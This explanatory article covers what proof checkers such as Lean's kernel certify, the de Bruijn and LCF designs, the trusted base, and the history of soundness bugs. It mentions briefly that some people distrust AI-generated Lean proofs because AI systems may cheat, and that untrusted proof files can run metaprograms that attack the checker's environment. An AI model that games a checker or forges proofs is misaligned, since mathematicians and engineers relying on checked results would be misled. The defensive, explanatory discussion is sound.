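# What machine-checked proof certifies, and the trusted base of proof checkers

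## What does a proof checker check, and what has to be trusted?

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical statement and a proposed proof, both written in an exact formal language, and accepts or rejects the proof. Mathematicians use proof checkers to check theorems, and engineers use them to check claims about software and chips, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory. The checker is usually part of a proof assistant, which is software in which people or programs write formal statements and proofs. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle and HOL Light are older.

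People used to type formal proofs by hand. The one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines, Hales reports. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, more than anyone is going to read. In November an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that the people who rushed to find out whether it was valid ran a checker on it. Anyone who believes such a theorem is mostly trusting a program's verdict, so it matters what that verdict covers and what could make it wrong.

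### Statements, rules and proof terms

A formal statement is an expression in a language with a fixed grammar, where every symbol has an exact definition. An inference rule lets us derive a statement of one form from statements of another. About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert used these two ideas to define a proof, and Nesterov (2026) restates his definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. A proof is a list of formal statements. Each one is either an axiom, which belongs to a fixed set of statements that need no proof, or a statement "B" that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "A implies B".

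Checking such a list is mechanical, even though finding it may take a century. A program goes through the entries in order and checks whether each one is an axiom. If it isn't, the program searches for a pair of earlier entries from which it follows.

Lean and Rocq use a different format, type theory, in which a whole proof is one expression. A type is a kind of thing. For example, `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, and the expression `3` has type `Nat`. Bertrand Russell introduced type theory in 1903, after finding that careless reasoning about sets leads to contradiction. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves, for instance, would have to both be a member of itself and not be one. Hales explains that in a typed language, writing down such an object is a syntax error.

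In Lean, every proposition is a type whose members are its proofs, so `t : P` reads "t is a proof of P". A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so Lean uses the same arrow, `A → B`, for implications and function types. Hilbert's rule (modus ponens) becomes function application, because applying a proof of `A → B` to a proof of A gives a proof of B. Lean's tutorial also describes a second view, which treats this as a coding trick that represents each false proposition by an empty type and each true one by a type with one member. On either view, an expression that carries a complete proof is called a proof term.

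### One proof by hand

The statement `A → (B → A)` means that if A holds, then A still holds when B does too. A proof in Lean is `fun a b => a`, a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the proof of A.

That short form leaves out the types, which Lean's elaborator fills in. The kernel, which makes the final decision to accept or reject the proof, receives the explicit version, `fun (a : A) => fun (b : B) => a`. It first confirms that the claimed statement is a proposition and not, for example, a number. Then it works out the type of the term. The steps below follow the rules in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker.

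| Step | Expression | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `fun (a : A) => …` | The input's type must really be a type | `A` is a proposition, so it passes; record `a : A` and go inside |
| 2 | `fun (b : B) => …` | The same | `B` passes; record `b : B` and go inside |
| 3 | `a` | A variable has the type on record for it | `A` |
| 4 | `fun (b : B) => a` | A function's type runs from its input's type to its body's type | `B → A` |
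| 5 | `fun (a : A) => fun (b : B) => a` | The same | `A → (B → A)` |
| 6 | The type from step 5 and the claimed statement | The two must be equal | They are, and the kernel accepts |

(A and B are variables too, so the full statement begins "for all propositions A and B". The kernel treats those two inputs in the same way.)

If one letter changes and the term becomes `fun a b => b`, steps 1 and 2 go through as before. Step 3 gives `B`, step 4 gives `B → B`, and step 5 gives `A → (B → B)`. At step 6 the kernel compares this with `A → (B → A)`, finds `B` where `A` should be, and rejects the term. The rejection means only that this term does not prove the statement, which is still true and provable.

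Sometimes no term will do. Padmasola (2024), in *TPIL4*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, tried to prove `p → q` with `fun hp => fun hq => hq` and asked which expression would make the types match. That term has type `p → (q → q)`. Another user pointed out that no expression could work, because nothing connects an arbitrary p to an arbitrary q. (In everyday use the elaborator reports a mismatch like this before the kernel ever sees the term. A kernel that received the raw term would reject it as well.)

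Longer proofs also rely heavily on the rule for application. To find the type of `f x`, the kernel checks that `f` is a function and that the type of `x` equals the type `f` expects. A proof fails this check if it cites a lemma without supplying a proof of the lemma's hypothesis.

The kernel treats expressions as equal when they compute to the same thing, such as `2 + 3` and `5`, so two types can match even if they are written differently. To check whether they match, the kernel has to unfold definitions and run calculations. For speed, it can do whole-number arithmetic with a library for very large integers, and an error in that library could lead the kernel to accept an invalid proof.

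### What surrounds the kernel

People usually write serious proofs using tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", rather than as bare terms. Lean then runs code that builds the corresponding pieces of proof term. Such code is a metaprogram, meaning that it runs while Lean processes a proof file and can build or alter declarations. A metaprogram can be arbitrarily complicated, but if a bug makes it produce a bad term, the kernel rejects the term, so, as Lean's reference manual states, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the whole system. This separation helps Lean meet the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small independent program can check.

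After the kernel accepts a theorem or definition, Lean adds it to a store called the environment, and later proofs can refer to it by name. The environment is a weak spot because a metaprogram may manage to add something the kernel never checked. Lean's manual describes a separate tool that runs the stored contents through the kernel again.

Some entries in the environment, such as axioms, need no proof. The kernel checks that an axiom is a well-formed statement and then admits it, whatever it asserts. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, but users can declare more.

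Inductive types are a less obvious case. An inductive type is a data type defined by its constructors, the ways to build its members. The natural numbers have two: zero is a number, and the successor of a number is a number. Lean derives a recursor from the constructors. Lean's *Inductive Types* explains that this recursor serves as the type's induction principle. Each new inductive type therefore adds a principle of reasoning, and a bad one could do as much harm as a bad axiom.

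Suppose Lean allowed a type `Bad` with a single constructor, `mk`, whose input is a function from `Bad` to `False`, where `False` is the proposition that should have no proof. Every member of `Bad` would contain such a function. Let `g` be the function that takes a member of `Bad`, extracts the function inside and applies it to that same member. The result is a proof of `False`, so `g` is also a function from `Bad` to `False`. That makes `mk g` a member of `Bad`, and `g (mk g)` is a proof of `False`. This is a close relative of Russell's paradox. The kernel blocks it by rejecting any constructor that takes a function whose input type mentions the new type.

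### Consistency, soundness and why False proves everything

A system is consistent if it contains no proof of `False`. In Lean's manual, consistency of Lean's core theory means that there is no "axiom-free closed term of type `False`", where "closed" means the term has no loose variables standing for unproved assumptions.

`False` is an inductive type with no constructors. A proof about every member of an inductive type needs one case for each constructor, so a proof about every member of `False` needs none. Any proposition therefore follows from a proof of `False`. Lean calls this step `False.elim`, and logicians call it the principle of explosion. Lean's tutorial demonstrates it in two lines, the first declaring an axiom `unsound : False` and the second proving `1 = 0` with the term `False.elim unsound`.

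Anything can be proved from `False`, including the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, and the claim that a certain autopilot never fails. This is why people who look for errors in checkers try to prove `False`. A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof its logic does not allow. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative formalization in Lean, notes that someone could exploit such a bug to obtain a kernel-certified proof of `False`. Accepting a contradiction has the same result. Lean defines "not P" as `P → False`, so if a checker ever accepts proofs of both P and "not P", applying the second to the first gives `False`. Earlier proofs that did not involve the bug remain as sound as before, but the checker's acceptance alone no longer distinguishes them from invalid ones.

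Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A system is sound if everything it proves is true in the intended interpretation. A system whose only axiom about addition is 2 + 2 = 5 can't prove a contradiction, because no other axiom constrains the plus sign, but it proves a statement that is false for ordinary addition.

The standard way to argue that a type theory is consistent is to interpret it in set theory. Each type stands for a set, each term for a member of its type's set, and `False` for the empty set. If every rule respects this interpretation, a proof of `False` would be a member of the empty set, so no such proof exists. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), uses "consistent" in this sense for one of Lean's newer checkers, and adds that the argument assumes that the set theory is itself consistent. Hales offers mathematicians a related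 reassurance by pointing to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates standard set theory into a type theory of Lean's family, and a dialect of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Trusting the logic therefore requires somewhat more faith than most mathematicians already place in set theory, but not a wholly different kind.

### Pollack's two questions

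In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), Robert Pollack, a computer scientist then at Aarhus University, imagined being given a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, almost thirty years before one existed. He divided the problem of believing such a proof into two parts.

To ask "Is it a theorem?" is to ask whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system. A machine can answer this formal question, but one then has to decide whether to believe the machine. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, through discussion and reuse, and that they could only take a machine-checked proof on blind faith or not at all. Pollack agreed about how trust develops, but he thought machine-checked proofs could gain it the same way, because readers can study a short checking program and other people can check the same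 proof again with their own programs.

The question "What theorem is it?" is about whether the conclusion means what people claim it means. It has, in the words of Pollack's abstract, "no technical answer", because one side of the comparison is an idea in someone's head. To answer it, a person has to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use in turn, and any outstanding assumptions, but can skip the proof and its private lemmas. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, shows a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean processes without error but that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero.

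Two features of Lean complicate that reading. First, people read the text of a statement, while the kernel works on the expression that the elaborator made from that text. The elaborator doesn't have to be trusted to build proofs, but it also translates the statement, and if it mistranslated the statement, the kernel would correctly accept a proof of the mistranslated version. Pollack made the general point that readers cannot believe anything a checker reports unless they understand how the printed formula relates to the checker's internal one. Second, *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes what the kernel certifies as a conditional, that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. If the hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them by the principle of explosion, even when the checker has no bugs.

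Lean's manual still distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and warns that Lean can establish only the first. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviews any proof. The project likewise reduces review to whether the proof passed the checker and whether the statement is the intended one.

### The trusted base

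Some writers use "trusted computing base" for the kernel alone, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) does. Someone who has to act on a proof needs a wider notion, in which the trusted base is everything whose failure could make an accepted proof misleading. This wider base has five parts.

1. The statement, with all the definitions it uses, must express the claim that people take it to express.
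2. The logic and any added axioms must be consistent, and sound for the reading people give them.
3. The checker must accept only proofs that the logic allows.
4. The checker's surroundings, meaning the process it runs in, the compiler that built it and the hardware underneath, must carry out the check faithfully and report its real outcome.
5. The formal model must match the part of the world it describes, whenever the theorem is about a program, a chip or anything else outside mathematics.

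Pollack's second question concerns the statement, and his first concerns the checker and the platform it runs on. He thought the checker deserved most of the attention, because he judged it unlikely that a platform fault would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same mistake. He still thought that relying on hardware involved a philosophical loss, because a reader can understand a short program completely, but the belief that a processor will execute it depends on physics, which is empirical.

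The fifth part does not apply to pure mathematics. In engineering it can be the hardest to establish, and it may be outside what the kernel checks. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a chip design for which Lean's kernel checks the path from the specification to the design files that the project generates. Other tools have to check that the hardware code matches those files and that the final circuit description matches the code, because as of August 2026 no public tool could translate arbitrary hardware code into Lean.

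The trusted base does not include the proof's author. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person, a tactic or an AI system produced it. Lean's manual still puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends stricter checking for both, because a Lean proof arrives as source code, and metaprograms in that code can perform arbitrary actions when they run. An untrusted author can therefore attack the checker's environment before the kernel checks any terms.

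## Why is a small checker thought to be enough?

A kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so readers can trust the checker instead of the author. This helps only if the checker is easier to trust. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early proof checker Automath, argued that it is, because a checker can be small even when the proofs are enormous. Barendregt and Wiedijk turned his argument into a requirement in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, where a proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it allows "independent checking by a small program". According to Simpson (1998), in *Barendregt's ideas on "computational f.o.m."*, Barendregt was already using the name in January 1998 for the requirement that a simple program be able to decide whether a proof is correct.

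### The argument, premise by premise

Finding proofs is hard, and no program can reasonably do it for every provable statement. Appel, Michael and colleagues trace this to the incompleteness results of Gödel and Turing in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003). No prover of bounded size is general enough, so developers keep adding features until their prover can prove the theorems they care about, and the resulting program is large and difficult to trust.

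A proof checker can be small because it only has to confirm that each step of a proof follows one of the logic's rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk fit all the rules of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "implies", "for all" and "there exists", into one small figure. The checker's size depends on the number of rules, not the length of the proof, so a short program can check several megabytes of proof.

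A small checker is short enough for a person to read. Pollack described this as an indirect way of using one's own understanding, since the reader understands the mechanism that checks proofs rather than the proof itself. If the mechanism were too complex to understand, it would need another tool to check it, and that tool would need checking too. In *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, Barendregt (2007) concludes that the last tool must have "a basic simplicity" to prevent this infinite regress.

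If these premises hold, nobody has to trust the prover, the tactics or the author. But they don't hold for every system. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, co-creator of the prover NQTHM, that for a long time the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked combined, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them.

Checking also has to be feasible, and some correct proofs would take too long to check. Pollack's example is a proof that the Ackermann function's value at 100, minus itself, is zero. The function grows so fast that a checker could never finish computing this value in practice. A proof that requires computing it therefore can't be checked, but a proof that uses the general fact that n − n = 0 is trivial to check.

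In ordinary use, Lean proofs pass this test easily. De Moura reports that con-leche, one of the checkers that now ship with Lean, checks all of Mathlib, a mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. He also warns that the current method of exporting proofs to external checkers will not scale to the largest new projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

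### Theorems as a protected type

The de Bruijn criterion requires a complete proof that a second program can read. In 1972, Robin Milner found that storing such proofs took too much memory. His proof assistant, Stanford LCF, kept filling up a computer with little more than one megabyte, so for its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to keep the theorems and discard the proof steps. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes Milner's colleague Mike Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out earlier parts of a proof to make room.

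Milner still needed a guarantee that every theorem in memory had come from a proof. He got it from the type system of ML, a programming language he designed for the purpose. In ML, a programmer can define an abstract type, whose values can be created only by a fixed set of functions. In the LCF architecture, theorems form such a type, and the functions that create them are the axioms and inference rules.

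The statement `A → (B → A)`, which Lean proves with the stored term `fun a b => a`, takes three function calls in a system of this kind:

1. A function for assumptions returns the theorem "A follows from A and B".
2. A function for implications moves B out of the assumptions and returns "`B → A` follows from A".
3. The same function moves A out and returns "`A → (B → A)` follows from no assumptions".

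The system can now discard the first two theorems. A programmer who tries to skip the calls and declare that `False` is a theorem gets a type error, because no function produces that value. Tactics must also use the kernel's functions, so a faulty tactic can't create a false theorem if the kernel and the language work properly, as in Lean. HOL Light and Isabelle use this architecture.

The two designs leave different things to trust. Under the de Bruijn criterion, a sceptic can write a checker from scratch and needs to trust only that checker, the machine it runs on, the logic and the statement. An LCF system hands over no certificate, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel. (Isabelle can record proof terms, but Tobias Nipkow, one of its developers, noted in a 2016 mailing-list exchange among Makarius, Pollack and Paulson and others that checking them relies on much of the same infrastructure.)

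An LCF system also depends on its programming language. If a program can get around the type system, it can forge a theorem without calling any rule. Pollack thought that Standard ML, a later version of Milner's language, was perhaps too complicated for people to establish the necessary properties. Kubota reports that Makarius Wenzel, another Isabelle developer, considers HOL Light's kernel provably safe but OCaml, the language it runs in, an unsafe environment.

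### How small do checkers get?

Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest useful checker for a real application. They chose proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted supplier sends a program with a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient runs the program only if the checker accepts the proof, so a bug in the checker can become a security hole.

Their trusted base came to less than 2,700 lines. They cite measurements of 50,000 to 200,000 lines for systems that run Java programs, and an average of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in early browsers that ran Java. Most of what the recipient had to trust was the safety specification, which gives the theorem its meaning. It took 1,865 lines, of which 1,005 described what the instructions of the Sparc processor do. The C program that checked the proofs and loaded the code took only about 800.

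Keeping the checker that small required larger proofs. A proof can leave out the obvious parts if the checker reconstructs them, but reconstruction takes complicated code. A proof that includes everything repeats the same formulas many times and can be exponentially longer than one that leaves those parts out. Appel and colleagues sent the full proof as a graph that stores each repeated expression once, which also meant the checker didn't have to parse text.

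General-purpose kernels are mostly bigger. *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, a grant proposal Wiedijk wrote after 2006, lists the sizes of five kernels and gives typical error rates of about 2 bugs per thousand lines for production software and perhaps 0.1 for software on space missions. Multiplying a kernel's size by an error rate gives a rough estimate of how many bugs it has, and the estimate grows with size.

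| System | Kernel lines, as Wiedijk counted them | Bugs at 2 per 1,000 lines | Bugs at 0.1 per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 700 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| HOL4 | 6,000 | 12 | 0.6 |
| ProofPower | 7,000 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Rocq (then Coq) | 14,000 | 28 | 1.4 |

These figures are not estimates of soundness bugs, because many errors only make a checker crash or reject a valid proof, and people examine kernels more carefully than ordinary software. They are also old. In a more recent Hacker News discussion, a commenter put HOL Light's kernel at about 500 lines in a single file and said Lean's takes up a directory of C++ code.

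A checker's small size helps only if people read the code, and whether they do depends on its language as well as its length. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself, and gives as one reason that Lean users can then more easily see how the system checks a term.

How much a remaining bug matters depends on who is sending the proofs. A 2016 post on the logician Andrej Bauer's blog, Mathematics and Computation, describes mathematics as a cooperative activity that copes easily with mistakes, and treats proof-carrying code as an adversarial case with different requirements. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker, written in 6,616 lines of C, for small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. In a test, the operating system loaded two programs with forged certificates when it used an earlier checker, but rejected them when it used Keel.

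### Paulson's objection to large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, co-creator of Isabelle, thinks that systems such as Lean and Rocq have moved away from the original idea. He made this argument in July 2026, just after Lean's kernel and an outdated second checker had both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes stored proofs as dead weight, like a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown. Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He also observes that only systems with stored proofs seem to need everything in the kernel.

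He uses "everything" to mean features such as inductive types and recursive functions, for which Lean's kernel has built-in rules. HOL systems start with a little logic and a theory of functions, and their users or developers derive the rest as theorems. Paulson borrows a phrase from Bertrand Russell, who wrote that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

The even numbers show the work that an inductive definition takes. We want to define them by two rules: 0 is even, and if n is even, so is n + 2. Let F be the operation that takes a set S of numbers and returns the set containing 0 and every n + 2 with n in S. F is monotone, meaning that enlarging S never removes anything from F(S). Now define the even numbers as the intersection of all sets S for which F(S) is contained in S. By a standard theorem, this is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. Induction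 follows from the definition. If a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 2 whenever it holds for n, then the set of numbers with that property is one of the sets in the intersection, so every even number has the property.

This construction also rules out the paradoxical type `Bad`, whose only constructor takes a function from `Bad` to `False`. Here F(S) would be the set of functions from S to the empty set. This set has exactly one element if S is empty and none otherwise, so enlarging S can shrink F(S), and F is not monotone. The derivation therefore fails, and no type is defined. Lean's kernel needs a special check to reject `Bad`, and a mistake in that check would make `False` provable in Lean. In a HOL system, a mistake in the code that automates the derivation would normally just make the derivation fail.

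Paulson concludes that anyone whose main concern is soundness should use HOL Light or HOL4. He concedes that Isabelle has had more bugs than those two, though still few.

### Why Lean and Rocq compute in the kernel

One reason for a bigger kernel is that some proofs need a lot of calculation. The proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, requires checking 633 configurations and involves millions of cases. Barendregt and Wiedijk describe two ways to handle this. A system can verify every step as an inference and then discard the steps, which suits the LCF architecture, or it can adopt what they call the Poincaré Principle, under which certain equations need no proof because an algorithm can check them.

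Systems that store their proofs often choose the second option because a stored proof that listed every step of a long calculation would be huge. If the kernel does the calculation itself, the proof can leave those steps out. The kernel then has to run recursive functions, so it needs rules for defining them and making sure they terminate. HOL Light's kernel, by contrast, does almost no evaluation beyond applying a function to its argument, and users build everything else on top, according to a commenter on Hacker News. This difference explains much of the pattern Paulson noticed.

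Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that the principle strains the de Bruijn criterion, but think it is justified because the basic steps of a general model of computation are simple. Combinatory logic, for example, has only two rules. A stronger view, from Bauer's blog, Mathematics and Computation, is that computation needs no independent justification, because even traditional logic has to substitute one expression for another, and a system that does that is already close to a programming language.

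That seems right for a small evaluator, but it is a weaker defence of Lean's kernel, which also handles complicated families of inductive types and can use a fast arithmetic library. Paulson wrote that he wasn't sure why such type theories could not derive these features from a more basic calculus. Breitner has since shown that to a large extent they can. In August 2026 he announced a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones, including the natural numbers and equality. The tool proves the type's computation rules as theorems, however, so a proof that relied on one would have to cite it, whereas Lean's kernel now just computes the result. The large kernel makes checking faster and proofs shorter, but Lean's developers have started to reconsider how much of it they want, and de Moura says one of them is working on simpler kernels.

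De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, defends stored proofs on the grounds that they let the kernel run in a separate process, where it is unaffected by what the rest of Lean has done. Two days after Paulson's remark about second checkers, de Moura replied that an AI-assisted search had found several more errors in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda had caught all of them. People were deliberately looking for these errors, but the result does show that a second checker sometimes catches errors the first one misses.

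### Reading the proof itself

Neither architecture checks the proof as its author wrote it. Paulson's 2022 post recommends a third source of confidence, formal proofs that people can read, with the intermediate claims spelled out. A mathematician who distrusts computers will not be reassured by a kernel, or by a second checker, which is "still a great heap of computer code", but can go through a readable proof by eye. The reader can also notice a wrong definition, because it makes the argument take an unexpected course.

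Most formal proofs are not like this. Barendregt and Wiedijk print a Coq proof that the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits, a fact from first-year calculus, and comment that even a Coq specialist could not follow it without studying it closely at a computer. They then rewrite it in the style of Mizar, an older proof assistant in which the user writes out each intermediate claim and the facts it follows from.

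In the 2016 exchange, Mark Adams, who works on HOL systems, objected that readable proofs help little with highly automated steps, such as the inequalities in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Length is now a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take five months to read at one line per second, day and night. Shortening proofs helps only so much. Hales reports that pruning cut an AI-generated proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. People can still read the statement, the definitions and perhaps an outline of the argument, but they depend on the checker for the rest.

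### Is proof a social process?

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis would have seen that dependence as the problem, because they held that people come to believe a proof only through the "social mechanisms of the mathematical community".

For the hardest theorems, those mechanisms already require most people to rely on others. Barendregt and Wiedijk recall that twelve specialists refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that most mathematicians believe it without having followed the details. The classification of the finite simple groups, announced in 1979, took about 10,000 pages and relied on "well-known" results, some of which were invalid. Experts can also miss mistakes for years, as they did with the proof of the four-colour theorem that Alfred Kempe published in 1879.

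Pollack wanted to put checkers through the same process. If mathematicians settled on a few logics, experts would need to referee only a few simple checkers, and people would come to trust each one as they used it on more proofs. They would come to trust definitions in the same way, as the definitions became part of a shared library. Something like this has happened with Lean. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena, and thousands of people work with the definitions in Mathlib or in projects built on it.

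The community also does not treat a checker's verdict as all or nothing. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that three papers without such code have since been retracted over a sign error. It also reports that some people take the Lean code in the other papers as settling whether the results are correct, while others dismiss it because Lean has had a soundness bug and AI systems may cheat. The post rejects both views and proposes tests that readers can run.

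But part of the objection still holds. The social process also spreads understanding, and a checker can accept a proof that nobody understands. Barendregt and Wiedijk noticed this on a small scale when they formalized mathematics themselves and found that it is possible to finish a proof before fully understanding it. This lack of understanding is a real loss to mathematics, though it is no reason to doubt the theorem.

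### Does a checked proof rest on physics?

Pollack had hoped to show that believing a machine-checked proof raises only the problems that believing an ordinary one does. He admitted that he hadn't quite succeeded, because machine checking depends on physics, and that verifying the hardware and software doesn't remove this dependence. The verification relies on a model of how the hardware behaves, and that model can only be tested by experiment. The verification is also a proof too long to read, so it needs a trusted checker, which is what it was supposed to give us. Pollack suggested that a very simple machine, one that a person could understand directly, might avoid this circularity, but it would still depend on physics.

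One reply is that brains are physical too. A mathematician reading a proof relies on short-term memory and on recognizing the same symbol each time it appears. Pollack accepted this, but he thought the cases differ because we have no empirical theory of thinking that could turn out to be wrong, and no such theory could overrule the subjective experience of understanding. He called it paradoxical that we therefore demand more justification from the machine than from ourselves.

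Relying on a machine does not seem to leave a mathematician worse off, because people can compare computers with one another much more easily than they can compare brains. In 1994, for example, Intel's Pentium processor was found to get certain divisions wrong. Running a calculation again on the same model of chip could have repeated the error, but a different processor would have exposed it. Pollack concluded that no method gives absolute certainty, since everyone has at some time believed a proof and later found a mistake in it, but that formal proof can still give more confidence than conventional proof.

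## How often have proof checkers accepted false proofs, and why?

Isabelle, Rocq and Lean have all had soundness bugs, and people have got each of them to accept a proof of `False`, usually to demonstrate a bug they had found. Breitner, who helps develop Lean, recalls very few such discoveries over many years, followed by a short spike in 2026, when AI models became good at finding these bugs. Other proof assistants had a spike too.

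### A proof that cites itself

One very simple bug would let a theorem serve as its own proof. Suppose someone submits this line to a kernel:

`theorem bad : False := bad`

The claimed statement is `False`, and the proof term is just the name `bad`. To find the type of a name, the kernel looks it up in the environment, which stores everything the kernel has accepted so far. A correct kernel checks the proof term before adding the theorem to the environment, so it doesn't find `bad` there and rejects the proof.

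Now suppose a programmer writes a kernel that adds the name and the statement first and checks the proof afterwards. This time the lookup succeeds and returns `False`, which matches the claimed statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. Every typing rule worked correctly, but the kernel didn't check that the proof cited only earlier entries, so the proof could cite itself. That check ensures that every chain of citations leads back to axioms and basic rules instead of running in a circle.

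Suppose a function `f` takes a number n and returns `f n`, and its author declares that the result has type `False`. The types match, because if `f n` has type `False`, so does the body of the function. A checker that only compares types would therefore accept `f 0` as a proof of `False`, even though the function never returns anything because it keeps calling itself on the same input. Real kernels don't have a gap this obvious, but they can't ban functions that call themselves, because a proof by induction is a recursive function that uses its proof for n to build its proof for n + 1.

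A kernel therefore has to make sure that recursion always moves to a smaller input. Rocq's kernel does this with a termination check. Lean's kernel allows recursion in proofs only through recursors, which go from a value to the smaller values it was built from. Programmers can mark other recursive definitions `unsafe`, and the kernel ignores these when it checks ordinary definitions.

A circle can also pass through several definitions. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found one in Isabelle in 2015. Isabelle users can define constants, and they can define a new type as the set of values with some property. Isabelle checked for circles among the constants, but not for circles that went from a constant to a type and back. A user could make a truth value depend on the size of a type, and the size of that type depend on the same truth value, so that the value had to be both true and false.

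### Flawed rules, missing checks and shortcuts

The worst kind of soundness bug is a flaw in the logic itself, where the code correctly implements rules that are inconsistent. A second checker gives no protection, because if it implements the same rules faithfully, it accepts the same false proofs. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, which was therefore a member of itself, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it. Lean avoids this with a hierarchy of universes. `Prop`, the type of propositions, belongs to `Type`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and so on, so no universe belongs to itself. The Isabelle case was close to this kind, because the rule for which definitions to allow was itself too permissive.

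The Lean bugs found in 2026 appear to be errors in code, not in the logic, and de Moura says this of the one behind the false Collatz disproof. Mario Carneiro, who wrote *Lean4Lean*, had earlier proved Lean's logic consistent, assuming standard set theory and the existence of some very large infinite sets. That proof doesn't apply directly to Lean 4, which added a rule for structures and a more general form of inductive type. But de Moura reported in October 2026 that the newer checker con-leche comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory.

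More often, checkers accept false proofs because their code fails to check for something the logic forbids. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, one of the public tests that Lean's developers run on checkers, targets such a mistake. An exported proof file lists, for each inductive type, the recursor and the rules for computing with it. A checker should derive those rules again from the constructors and compare the two versions. A careless programmer might instead compare the imported rules with themselves, which always succeeds. The test file contains a wrong rule for the natural numbers, from which `False` follows, and a checker passes if it rejects the file.

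*Lean4Lean* points out that soundness bugs tend to be in code that has few tests because the developer never thought of the error.

The remaining source is shortcuts that make checking faster. Lean defines 1,000,000 as zero with the successor operation applied a million times, so adding it to another number by the definition takes a million steps. To avoid this, Lean's kernel uses a large-integer library, GMP. If the library gets even one product wrong, the same expression has one value by the library and another by the definition, and a proof that the two values are equal leads to `False`. Lean 4 had a soundness bug in its large-number arithmetic in 2022. GMP can also have errors. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), Lean can no longer be built with GMP versions before 6.3.0, because bugs in those versions can make its results unsound in corner cases.

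A cache, which stores results so that a program needn't compute them twice, can also go wrong. Lean's kernel constantly tests whether two expressions are equal, and its cache used to group expressions it had found equal. If the kernel had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it then treated a and c as equal without testing them.

Equality does carry over in this way, but the kernel's test misses some equalities. It may succeed for a and b, and for b and c, and still fail for a and c. With the cache, the result for a and c depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. A carefully built input could use this to produce a recursor whose type did not agree with its computation rule, and that mismatch allowed a proof of `False`. The cache never contained a false equation, but the kernel's code relied on getting the same result for the same comparison every time, and the cache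 broke that assumption. Lean's developers replaced the cache with one that stores each result only for the exact pair of expressions tested.

Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, which checks for this bug, lists several affected versions of the official kernel, of which the earliest is 4.28.0. Checkers that construct the recursor in their own way reject the test file.

### The record before 2026

Isabelle dates from 1986. In a January 2026 blog post, Paulson estimated that it has had roughly one soundness error a decade. One was the circular definitions of 2015, and another was a 2025 bug in its evaluation of code.

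Rocq had about one critical bug a year before 2026, and its developers keep a public list of them. Carneiro attributes the regular reports of unsoundness to complications from the many interacting features in the kernel.

Those reports influenced Lean's design. According to *Lean4Lean*, Lean's developers wanted a "leaner" kernel with simpler basic features, and from the start they cited this and Lean's several external checkers as reasons to expect fewer such problems. They were right for a while, as nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its whole release history.

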